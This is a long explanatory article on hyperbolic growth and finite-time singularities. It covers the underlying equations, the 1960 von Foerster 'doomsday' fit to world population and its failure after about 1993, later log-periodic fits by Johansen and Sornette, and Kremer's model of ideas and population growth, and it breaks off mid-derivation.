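# Hyperbolic growth and the singularity: the mathematics, the historical trends and the objections

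## What is hyperbolic growth?

A quantity grows hyperbolically when its growth rate, meaning its proportional increase per unit of time (such as 2% a year), rises as a power of its size. The equation for its growth then gives an infinite value on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant and the curve remains finite on every date. Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to world population, world output, lists of milestones in evolution and technology, and some measures of computing and artificial intelligence, and a few have offered the singular date as a forecast. The best known of these dates, 13 November 2026, comes from a curve that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted in 1960 to world population.

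### The growth equation and its solutions

Let y be the size of the quantity and t the time. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the equation behind the 1960 fit as

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a positive constant that sets the pace and B is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B, which shows what B does. If B is zero, size drops out and the growth rate is simply s. If B is 1, a quantity twice as large grows at twice the rate.

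For B = 0 the solution is the exponential curve

y = y₀·e^(st)

with y₀ the starting size. Its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by s. At 2% a year that makes 34.65 years, for the first doubling and for every later one.

For B above zero, collect the terms in y on one side, so that y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate from the start. The result is

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

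The right-hand side falls at a steady pace and hits zero at the time T = y₀^(−B)/(sB). A negative power of y can only reach zero if y itself becomes infinite, so T is the singular date. Written in terms of the time remaining, the solution becomes

y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

When B = 1, this is the hyperbola y = 1/[s(T − t)], and the quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. When B = ½, it quadruples each time. Negative values of B give growth slower than exponential. For example, B = −1 gives a straight line.

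The usual rival to both curves is the logistic or S-curve, which has a ceiling K:

dy/dt = r·y·(K − y)

Here the growth rate is r(K − y), which starts near rK while y is small and falls to zero as y approaches K. The solution, y = K/[1 + (K/y₀ − 1)·e^(−rKt)], looks exponential at first, increases by the largest amount per year when y = K/2, and then levels off towards K.

The logistic equation can become the hyperbolic one if its ceiling, K, rises. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) let K rise with population, arguing that tools, farming and vaccines all increase the number of people the Earth can carry. If K grows as a power of y greater than 1, it soon becomes so much larger than y that subtracting y makes little difference, and the equation reduces to the growth equation with B equal to that power. This derivation depends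 on the form of the logistic term. In the form above, a higher ceiling also means faster growth. Many textbooks instead use r·y·(1 − y/K), in which a rising ceiling produces at most exponential growth at rate r.

### How much time is left

The expression for T simplifies. Since s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, and any moment can serve as the start,

time left before the singularity = 1/(B × current growth rate)

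This formula follows from Roodman's solution and uses B and the current growth rate to calculate when the quantity becomes infinite. If B = 1 and the growth rate is 2% a year, 50 years remain. After 25 years, the quantity has doubled, its growth rate is 4% a year, and 25 years remain.

Weaker feedback delays the singularity but does not prevent it. At the same 2% growth rate, the singularity is 100 years away if B = ½ and 500 years away if B = 0.1. Johansen and Sornette point out that any positive exponent, however small, is enough to produce one. An error in the growth rate or in B also shifts the date. With B fixed at 1, a growth rate of 1.5% puts the singularity 67 years away, and a rate of 2.5% puts it 40 years away. The date depends on the starting size as well as on s and B, which is why mathematicians call the singularity "movable".

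Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time if each takes half as long as the one before. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of a population of two that grows at 2% a year until it doubles, then at 4% until it doubles again, then at 8%, and so on. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.3 and the third 8.7. After nine doublings, the population is 1,024 and 69.16 years have passed. The whole series, 34.65 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), adds up to 34.65 × 2, or 69.3 years. They compare it to Zeno's paradox of the arrow, which arrives even though it must cover half the remaining distance, then half of what is left, without end.

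The formula gave 50 years for what looks like the same process. The stepped version takes 19 years longer because it holds the growth rate fixed within each doubling. In the continuous equation, the rate rises from 2% to 4% during the first doubling, which therefore takes 25 years. The second takes 12.5, the third 6.25 and so on, for a total of 50. Each doubling in the stepped version, and therefore the total, takes about 1.39 times as long as in the continuous one. Using the higher rate throughout each doubling (4% for the first, 8% for the second) would give a total of 34.65 years, and the true answer lies between the two stepped totals.

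### Recognising the curve in data

On ordinary axes, exponential, hyperbolic and early logistic growth all appear to rise slowly at first and then steeply, but plotting them on different axes shows which is which.

The first plot shows the logarithm of y against time. An exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, a hyperbola bends upwards, and an S-curve starts straight and bends towards the horizontal. An upward bend shows that growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate is rising, but it does not prove that there is a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of feedback in AI research, gives the counterexample dy/dt = y·log(y), in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of y. The doubling times shrink towards zero, roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Unlike Zeno's series, this one has no finite sum,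 so y eventually passes every level but never reaches infinity in finite time. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

The same study states the general test. When the quantity has size y, it grows at speed f(y), so a small gain dy takes time dy/f(y). There is a singularity exactly when the sum of these times, from the present size to infinity, is finite. The sum is finite if f(y) is proportional to any power of y above the first. Anyone who assumes the power law dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) and finds B above zero therefore gets a singular date automatically, even though the data may show only that growth has been speeding up.

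The second plot is the reciprocal, 1/y, against time. For B = 1 the solution is 1/y = s(T − t), a falling straight line that meets the time axis on the singular date. On these axes an exponential approaches zero but never reaches it, and an S-curve levels off at 1/K. Nielsen (2016), in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth*, relies on this plot because, he argues, a hyperbola on ordinary axes creates an illusion of separate slow and fast phases, and departures from a straight line are easy to see. However, a 10% error moves the reciprocal by about 0.1 when y is 1 and by only about 0.001 when y is 100. Deviations in the distant past, when the quantity was small, are therefore easy to see, while recent ones, which matter most to a forecaster, are hard to see. For other exponents, one must plot y^(−B) to get a straight line, which requires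 knowing B beforehand.

The third plot puts the logarithm of y against the logarithm of the time remaining, T − t. Any hyperbola becomes a straight line with a slope of −1/B, so the exponent can be read off the graph. But the horizontal axis requires a value for T, which is what a forecaster wants to find out. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the same population figures. All three captured the acceleration, though the later dates fitted recent centuries better and early ones somewhat worse. Johansen and Sornette took this as a sign of how uncertain the date is. The axis also gives the stretch from 1,000 years to 100 years before T the same width as the stretch from 100 years to 10, which compresses whole millennia into a small part of the plot.

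A simpler test, which doesn't use dates, is to plot the growth rate in each period against size. Exponential growth gives a flat line, logistic growth a line that falls to zero at the ceiling, and hyperbolic growth a rising curve, s·y^B. If both axes are logarithmic, the rising curve becomes a straight line of slope B. The results are noisy, because a growth rate is calculated from the difference between two measurements, and a small error in either can be larger than that difference.

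Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart by eye on an untransformed graph. An exponential growing at 5% a year stays ahead of a hyperbola that starts from the same size and initially grows at 2% a year for about 44 years. The hyperbola then overtakes it, about six years before reaching its singularity.

### Growth in finite steps

The growth equation treats time as continuous, so the quantity feeds back on itself at every instant. Suppose instead that the feedback happens once a year, so that each year's increase is 2% of the square of the quantity's size at the start of the year. The table compares this with continuous growth from the same starting point.

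| Year | Exponential, 2% a year | Hyperbola (B = 1), continuous | The same rule in yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 4.37 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 | 7.22 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 18.1 |
| 55 | 3.00 | no value | 575 |
| 57 | 3.13 | no value | about 1 million |

In year 50, when the continuous solution ceases to exist, the stepped quantity is 18 times its starting size. Before long, its number of digits roughly doubles each year. It is still finite in every year, because only finitely many steps come before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This remains true if the square in the rule for the size of the steps is replaced by a cube, an exponential or any other function with finite values.

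Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) conclude in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that singularities are products of the continuous limit, the mathematical idealisation in which the time step shrinks to zero. They argue that real systems are discrete and finite, and that a discrete model can be run past the singular date. They illustrate this with 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet. In the continuous version of their model, the rate of milestones becomes infinite in about 2057. In the discrete version, which holds the rate fixed between one milestone and the next, the next two milestones fall in 2045 and 2065, the second of them after the singular date.

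The principle is right, but the illustration does not quite support it. Under that stepping rule, the rate rises by about half at every milestone, so each interval is about two-thirds as long as the one before. The first interval is the 45 years after 1970. As in the 69.3-year series, the intervals have a finite sum, here about 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2103. Holding the rate fixed within each step delays the singularity by a few decades but does not remove it, because the steps get shorter without limit.

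A growth process cannot reach a singularity if its steps have a minimum length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this precise with the notion of generation time, the time that one turn of the feedback loop takes. A singularity requires generation times that shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period, and gains that add up without bound. If the loop can never run faster than some minimum time, the first condition fails, however large the gain per turn. Generation time differs from doubling time, which also depends on the size of the gain. In the table, the yearly-step quantity grows about 145-fold between years 56 and 57, which is a doubling time of about seven weeks, while the generation time is one year throughout.

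Growing in yearly steps instead of continuously affects the end of a curve more than its early part. With 25 steps to go, the yearly version is within 3% of the continuous hyperbola, and with ten to go it is about 13% below. The two differ greatly only in the last few steps. A good hyperbolic fit over a long record is therefore compatible with discrete growth, and is not evidence that the infinite value at the end corresponds to anything real.

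Physicists usually take the singular point in such an equation to be where the equation stops applying. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of a dripping tap. The thinner the neck that holds a drop, the faster it thins, and the singularity marks the moment when the neck breaks and the drop falls. On this reading, some change should be expected near T, but the equation doesn't show what kind. Bellina and colleagues doubt that even this much can be inferred for populations and economies. The hyperbolic models of these contain no term for food, land or energy, which are what would cause a slowdown, so a date calculated from the models can hardly predict when it will come. The objection seems sound for any curve fitted to growth alone, but it doesn't apply to the drop, where the same physics produces the singularity and breaks the neck.

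### The mathematical and the technological singularity

Futurists use the word "singularity" differently, for a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. Only one, infinite progress in finite time, is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Sandberg found few if any people who thought it plausible. Using the same word for all of these can make a date fitted to data look like a prophecy. It also, as Sandberg complains, lets critics dismiss the whole idea as unphysical because nothing real becomes infinite. The computer scientist Ed Felten went further in *Why the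 Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, and argued that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied below the post that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and that most people would consider a rise to 10% or 100% a singularity even if nothing became infinite.

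An exponential curve has no singular date. It also has no "knee" where growth turns from gradual to explosive, although Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* made that idea popular. Moving along an exponential by a given number of years always multiplies its value by the same factor, so every stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same length. A plot that ends at year 100 seems to bend shortly before its right-hand edge, but extending the plot to year 200 moves the bend a century later. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil accepts that a network's growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million looks identical to its earlier doublings, and locates the transformation in the consequences. That may well be true of networks, but dating the transformation then requires knowing the consequences. His critic Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity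 Cannot Happen*, suggests defining the knee as the moment when an S-curve begins to fall below the exponential it had been following, which works only because an S-curve has a ceiling.

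## Did world population follow a hyperbola?

World population grew faster than exponentially for about three centuries, and from 1927 to 2000 it stayed within 15% of the hyperbola that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in *Doomsday* (1960). It is now far below the curve. According to the United Nations milestones that Johansen and Sornette quote, population reached 1 billion in 1804, 2 billion in 1927 and 4 billion in 1974, so the first doubling took 123 years and the second took 47. If the growth rate had kept rising in proportion to population, the next doubling would have taken about half as long as the second, and the world would have had 8 billion people by about 1998. It reached 8 billion in November 2022, 48 years after it reached 4 billion.

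### Coalitions against nature

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and colleagues accept this for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, whose numbers follow an S-curve. These organisms communicate too little to cooperate, so each competes with all the others. People can talk to one another and form coalitions. In the limit, the paper argues, humanity becomes a single player in a two-person game against nature, and a larger population may be better at removing hazards and improving living conditions. The growth rate would then rise with population. They wrote this as

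growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. The power 1/k is the feedback exponent B. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant and t₀ is the singular date, which they called "doomsday".

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that seemed to copy another. (An endnote adds that they left 1958 itself out of the calculations.) They then chose the constants by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, and obtained

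N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

with uncertainties of 5.50 years in the date, 0.14 × 10¹¹ in K and 0.009 in k. The root mean square error was about 7%, over a period in which the fitted population grows 28-fold. They had proposed that the growth rate might depend weakly on population, but a k of 0.990 makes B about 1.01, which is close to full proportionality. The fit is no evidence for coalitions in particular, since any mechanism that makes the growth rate proportional to population produces the same curve.

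The paper makes two claims about how reliable the date is. The first is that, given the equation and the population evidence of their day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30 and an observer in 1960 to within about ten. These errors shrink largely because less time was left. As a share of the time remaining, the error is about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and the 1960 observer.

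The second claim, that the extrapolation was modest because it went only 4% beyond the last observation, is true in calendar years but not in doublings of population. On the fitted curve, population doubles 4.8 times between the year 0 and 1958, another 4.1 times by the start of 2023, and infinitely often in the four years after that. The margin of 5.50 years covers how far errors in the estimates could move the date, but not the possibility that population stops following the equation.

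### The jokes and the proposal

The exact date, Friday 13 November, was a joke. The fit had an error of several years, too large to identify a single day, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Running the equation backwards, von Foerster and colleagues found at most 15,000 "Abominable Coal Men" in Tuscany 12 million years ago, a reference to a fossil ape then in the news. They dated a hypothetical Adam, when N equals 1, to about 200 billion years ago, and remarked that even astronomers had not proposed a universe that old. They assured readers that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". According to the equation, this would happen only at the very end, since each person would still have about two square metres of land one day before doomsday.

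TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, a news report from the same year, explained that von Foerster did not believe the human population would become infinite. He was using the equation to draw attention to where accelerating growth leads.

The argument behind the jokes was about birth control. Optimists of the time thought that technology would always feed a growing population, and pessimists expected resources to run out. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists on food, because population had kept close to the curve through several technological revolutions, and they expected this "adequate technology" to last at least three more generations. Nothing outside human control would then stop the growth, so people would have to stop it themselves. They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold population constant, and cared less about the level than about keeping it there.

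A population can stay constant only if its birth rate equals 1 divided by the average life span. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. TIME reported that von Foerster favoured heavy taxes on larger families, but the paper only lists such taxes, along with space travel, among measures that others had suggested.

The birth rate did fall, to slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Population is still growing, partly because people live longer, so a lower birth rate is needed to keep it constant. Von Foerster and colleagues had expected this problem and warned that control would become harder as the gap between births and deaths widened. Nothing suggests that their paper caused the fall in the birth rate, which has other explanations, including rising incomes and schooling.

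### Critics and early checks

The paper drew enough letters that *Science* printed them in two batches in 1961, each with a reply from the three authors. The second batch included a letter from the demographer Ansley Coale. In *Papers on World Population*, a collection of the exchange and its sequels, Umpleby also lists the authors' 1962 article "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

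Much of the dispute was about method. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality, and their projections assumed that population would stabilize. Von Foerster's side looked at total population over many centuries, found that its growth was accelerating, and added people's ability to communicate as a cause. The two sides also disagreed about how to handle data.

The 1962 title distinguishes projections, which describe what follows if certain conditions hold, from forecasts, which are claims about what will happen. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, because it makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, so what happens in 2026 cannot refute it. But the paper also makes forecasts, even if the tone is playful. It claims that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expresses considerable confidence that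 technology will keep up until then.

Some critics objected that the model ignored practical limits on how fast a human population can grow. In the equation, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining before the singularity, which comes to 1.5% in 1960, 9% at the start of 2016 and 99% one year before the singularity. At that last rate, even with no deaths, there would have to be almost one birth a year for every person alive, including men and children. The curve therefore had to fail before 2026. But the objection doesn't show when, and the actual growth rate began to fall long before biology would have forced it to.

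For three decades, the curve predicted world population well. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who says that in the 1970s and 1980s the calculations were more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and in 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was ahead of the equation in both periods. The equation gives 3.5 billion people for 1974, when there were 4 billion, and 4.7 billion for 1987, when there were 5 billion.

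Population was ahead of the curve in 1987, but this was weak evidence that it was still following the curve. Between 1960 and 1974, population grew by an average of about 2.0% a year and the curve by 1.7%, so population pulled ahead. Between 1974 and 1987, population grew by 1.7% a year and the curve by 2.1%. Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have shown that the lead was already shrinking.

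The physicist Richard Fowler also supported the hyperbola. In *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983), he held that the yearly increase in population depends on the square of its size, which is the growth equation with B equal to 1. By then the growth rate had been falling for more than a decade.

### When population left the curve

The table compares the 1960 equation, evaluated at the start of each year, with recorded or estimated population.

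| Year | Equation (billions) | Population (billions) | Population relative to equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | about 0.3 | three times as large |
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 | 18% above |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 | 7% above |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | 7% above |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 | 14% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 7% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 11% below |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.0 | 83% below |

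The date when world population departed from the hyperbola depends on the test. Johansen and Sornette put the peak growth rate at 2.1% a year in 1970, while the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by UA.News, places the peak in the early 1960s. The equation requires growth of more than 2.1% a year from about 1980 onwards, so by then at the latest population was growing too slowly to stay on the curve. The total was still above the curve, however, and did not drop below it until about 1993, the year that MacEachern and IBTimes UK both give. Linear interpolation between the UN's figures of 5 billion in 1987 and 6 billion in October 1999 gives the same year. By about 1997 the shortfall had reached 7%, the size of the typical error in the original fit. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the equation's constants, puts the departure at around 2000.

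On 13 November 2026 the world had roughly 8.3 billion people, the number the equation gave for 2004. The forecast is far too high even allowing for its margin of error. Moving the singular date 5.5 years later, to the middle of 2032, and keeping the other constants still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the actual number.

A fit to nearly two thousand years of estimates therefore held for only about 35 years after publication. This is less surprising given how uncertain the ancient estimates are. In the first row of the table, the curve gives 95 million people, while Johansen and Sornette use a figure of about 300 million. A single miss of that size among 24 estimates would have raised the root mean square error to at least 14%, twice what the paper reports, so the 1960 fit must have used a much lower ancient figure. If the higher figure is right, population only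 doubled in the first 1,600 years or so, while the curve rises about fivefold, and the hyperbola fits the last few centuries reasonably well but earlier ones badly.

Johansen and Sornette also caution that population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression model, because nobody counted the world's people at the time. These figures are smoother than the real history, which makes them easier to fit with a smooth curve. The errors of a historical fit are small partly because of how demographers filled in the gaps.

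### A later date from a more flexible curve

Johansen and Sornette returned to the question in 2001, when the slowdown was already visible. They used 18 UN population figures from the year 0 to 1998, and one version of their fit also included the 6 billion of October 1999. In that version, a plain power law in the time remaining before the singularity gave a date of 2078 and a power of 1.9. The power in the 1960 paper was 0.990. An earlier draft of the 2001 paper gave a date of 2095 and a power of 2.13.

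They considered this too uncertain, because population swings above and below the average trend. So they added a wave to the power law:

p(t) = A + B′(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) + φ)

Here p is the population, t_c the singular date and β a negative power. The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, so each wave is about 2.8 times shorter than the one before. Physicists call these log-periodic oscillations, and Johansen and Sornette had earlier used them to describe stock-market bubbles before crashes. Adding the wave to the population fit cut the root mean square error to about a quarter of its previous value and moved the singular date to 2056.

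The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula has seven constants and the data have at most 19 points. Johansen and Sornette reply that three of the seven (A, B′ and C) follow once the other four are set, so they should not count as free. But those three are still fitted to the data.

They then checked how the date changed when they removed figures from either end of the record. Dropping the oldest ones hardly affected it, with results between 2053 and 2059. Dropping recent ones had a larger effect:

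| Last population figure used | Singular date | Years still to go | Power of the time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 | 1.20 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 | 1.25 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 | 1.24 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 | 1.39 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 | 1.46 |

They treated the 1970 result as an outlier and summarised the rest as 2052 ± 10. In *2050*, a shorter essay for general readers, Johansen and Sornette give a 70% probability to the same range, 2042 to 2062.

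The third column, however, is evidence against a fixed singularity. Adding 30 years of data should have brought the date 30 years closer, but the date moved 28 years later, so it was about as far away at the end of the record as at the start. We would expect this if an equation that always has a singularity were fitted to growth that had stopped accelerating. The plain power law also implies growth that is too fast, at about 2.4% a year in 1999, whereas population had grown by an average of 1.5% a year since 1987.

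The fourth column shows why the date is hard to estimate. On a hyperbola, the growth rate equals the power divided by the years remaining, so a later date with a higher power gives much the same recent growth. Johansen and Sornette's fits to a world share index show the same trade-off. They fixed the date in advance and found a power of 0.88 for 2040, 1.01 for 2050 and 1.14 for 2060. On the web page with the adjustable equation, a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also gives what its author considers a reasonably nice fit to population.

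Johansen and Sornette's main argument for their date was that separate data series gave similar results. They fitted a more elaborate log-periodic formula to about 2,500 monthly values of the Dow Jones share index, extended back to 1790, and obtained 2053, close to the population estimate of 2056. World output and several other share indices also seemed compatible with a date around 2050.

The agreement is partly a result of selection. The Dow formula has many solutions that fit almost equally well, so Johansen and Sornette kept only those whose constants resembled the ones they had found in earlier crashes. This left five, with singular dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The 2053 solution fitted best, but its error was only about 0.01% smaller than that of the 2046 solution. A plain power law gave 2068. The series also overlap in what they measure, since a larger population produces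 more and supports more valuable companies. Johansen and Sornette took the match as a sign that population, capital and technology drive one another. If so, the match is less surprising and the series are less independent as evidence.

They read the singularity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, comparable to water freezing, and argued that friction and the finite size of the Earth would smooth out the singularity and keep the population finite. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster as it settles until friction stops it. On this view, the fall in the growth rate after 1970 is consistent with the singularity and shows that humanity has entered the transition, about 80 years before the critical date. They call this gap small because it is only 4% of the period they studied.

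That reading makes the date difficult to test, because the slowdown counts in its favour, as continued acceleration would have. The kind of change is equally open, since the scenarios they describe include a severe recession, a knowledge-based society that no longer seeks material growth, and the settlement of other planets followed by a new singularity centuries later. An S-curve would also produce a growth rate that peaks around 1970 and then declines, with no critical event in the 2050s.

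## Why would growth speed up as the economy gets larger?

Growth speeds up with size if a larger population has more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds a still larger population. This loop relies on what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a larger population has more inventors without needing more effort for each invention. Kremer (1993) modelled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* and tested the model on a million years of population figures. His model supplies the economic mechanism that the 1960 "doomsday" paper lacked.

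### From ideas to people and back

Output Y depends on the level of technology, A, and on population, N:

Y = A·N^α

Land is fixed, so α is less than 1 and each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Output per person, A·N^(α−1), therefore rises with technology and falls with population.

Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income per person is above some subsistence level, ȳ, and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts quickly, income stays at ȳ and technology determines how many people there are:

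N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 2/3, output per person falls only with the cube root of population, so doubling A raises population eightfold. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes the same hypothesis, that before industrialization better technology raised incomes only temporarily and led to a larger but not much richer population. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) starts from the observation that living standards barely rose for thousands of years while technology and population grew.

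The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

(1/A)·dA/dt = g·N

where g is research productivity per person. According to the equation for N, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

(1/N)·dN/dt = [g/(1−α)]·N

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B equal to 1.

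The loop alone does not imply a singularity. The economist Ronald Lee published a model of the same loop in 1988, but Roodman points out that its solutions are double exponentials, which never reach infinity.

The model applies to the whole area within which ideas spread, not to single countries. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was much richer than Zaire despite having fewer people, because Belgians could use technology invented elsewhere.

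### A million years of growth rates

To test the model, Kremer compiled population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and regressed the growth rate in each of 37 periods on population at the start of the period. If technology advanced independently of population, the regression line would be flat. The slope was 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, so growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The 1960 equation, fitted by a different method to a shorter record, implies almost the same slope, about 0.53.

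The table compares some of his growth rates with those that the regression line predicts.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth that followed (% a year) | Growth predicted by the regression (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 0.001 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139 | 0.024 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.087 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.189 | 0.137 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249 | 0.220 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.575 | 0.469 |
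| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.831 | 0.849 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The line fits well from about AD 1000 to 1960 but badly before that. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, population rose 24-fold, yet the growth rate was slightly lower at the end than at the beginning. These early errors hardly affect the 92%, because an error of 0.07 percentage points is tiny next to the modern rise from 0.5% to 2%. The regression is good evidence that growth was faster when population was in the billions than when it was in the millions, but weak evidence that growth was proportional to population throughout.

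Kremer acknowledges part of this problem. One of his tests suggests a break around 200 BC, with growth before then faster than the model predicts. He suggests this was because people were still settling new land. The sources also change at that date, from archaeology to records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. To argue that the result doesn't depend only on the industrial revolution, he cites average growth rates over long periods: less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Growth clearly accelerated, though the last doubling of the rate is small given how much larger the population had become.

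Random errors in the data should work against the model, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Three other population series give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. But agreement among the series is weaker evidence than it seems, because historians borrow from one another. For instance, Angus Maddison's widely used figures for the period before 1500 draw heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, Kremer's main source, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). The economist Brad De Long, in a paper hosted by the think tank Equitable Growth, also notes that estimates can be roughly the same without being correct.

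Roodman objects to how the regression handles chance. It adds an independent random error to the growth in each period, whether that period lasts ten years or a thousand. But in the model, a plague in one year leaves fewer people to have ideas in the next, so shocks compound. The errors over a century should therefore have a different distribution from those over a decade. Because it leaves this out, the regression probably understates how often history could have gone very differently. The objection applies more to the standard errors than to the upward slope.

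### Regions cut off by the sea

A correlation between population and its growth rate cannot show that more people produce more ideas, because any other force that accelerated over time would produce a similar pattern. Kremer therefore looked for separate populations to compare. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest.

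By 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology, as the model predicts. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to land area, the probability of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

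He also used the model to predict population densities. He assumed that every region started at the world's average density in 10,000 BC, chose the value of g/(1−α) that reproduces the Old World's actual density in 1500, and applied that value to the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
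| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts little change in Australia and Tasmania. But it predicts less than a sixth of the actual density for the Americas, even though the McEvedy and Jones figure used here for that density is at the low end of the estimates. It also needs a value of g/(1−α) more than six times the slope from the regression. With that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500, when world population was growing by about 0.25%, and would have become infinite about 73 years later. The fitted density is right only because the calculation stops before then. Kremer suggests that his figure for 10,000 BC may be too low and that sub-Saharan Africa should perhaps count as a separate region. Making both changes raises the prediction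 for the Americas to about 0.2.

The ranking is better evidence than the densities, but there are only four or five regions, and they differed in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, and Eurasia had far more large animals suitable for domestication than the Americas or Australia. The one-in-24 calculation assumes that every order would be equally likely if population didn't matter, which ignores these other possible causes. Tasmania is the most persuasive case because its people started with the same tools as their neighbours on the mainland and then fell behind.

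### When ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that a given number of people always raise technology by the same percentage. That becomes implausible if people find the easy ideas first. Kremer therefore also considers a more general research equation, which Jones had proposed:

dA/dt = g·N·A^φ

The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. At φ = 1 the equation reduces to the simple model. At φ = 0 each person adds the same absolute amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If φ is negative, the absolute amount each person adds also shrinks as technology grows.

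Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g·N·A^(φ−1). As long as income stays at subsistence, A is proportional to N^(1−α), and substituting this into the population equation gives

growth rate of population ∝ N^B, with B = 1 − (1−α)(1−φ)

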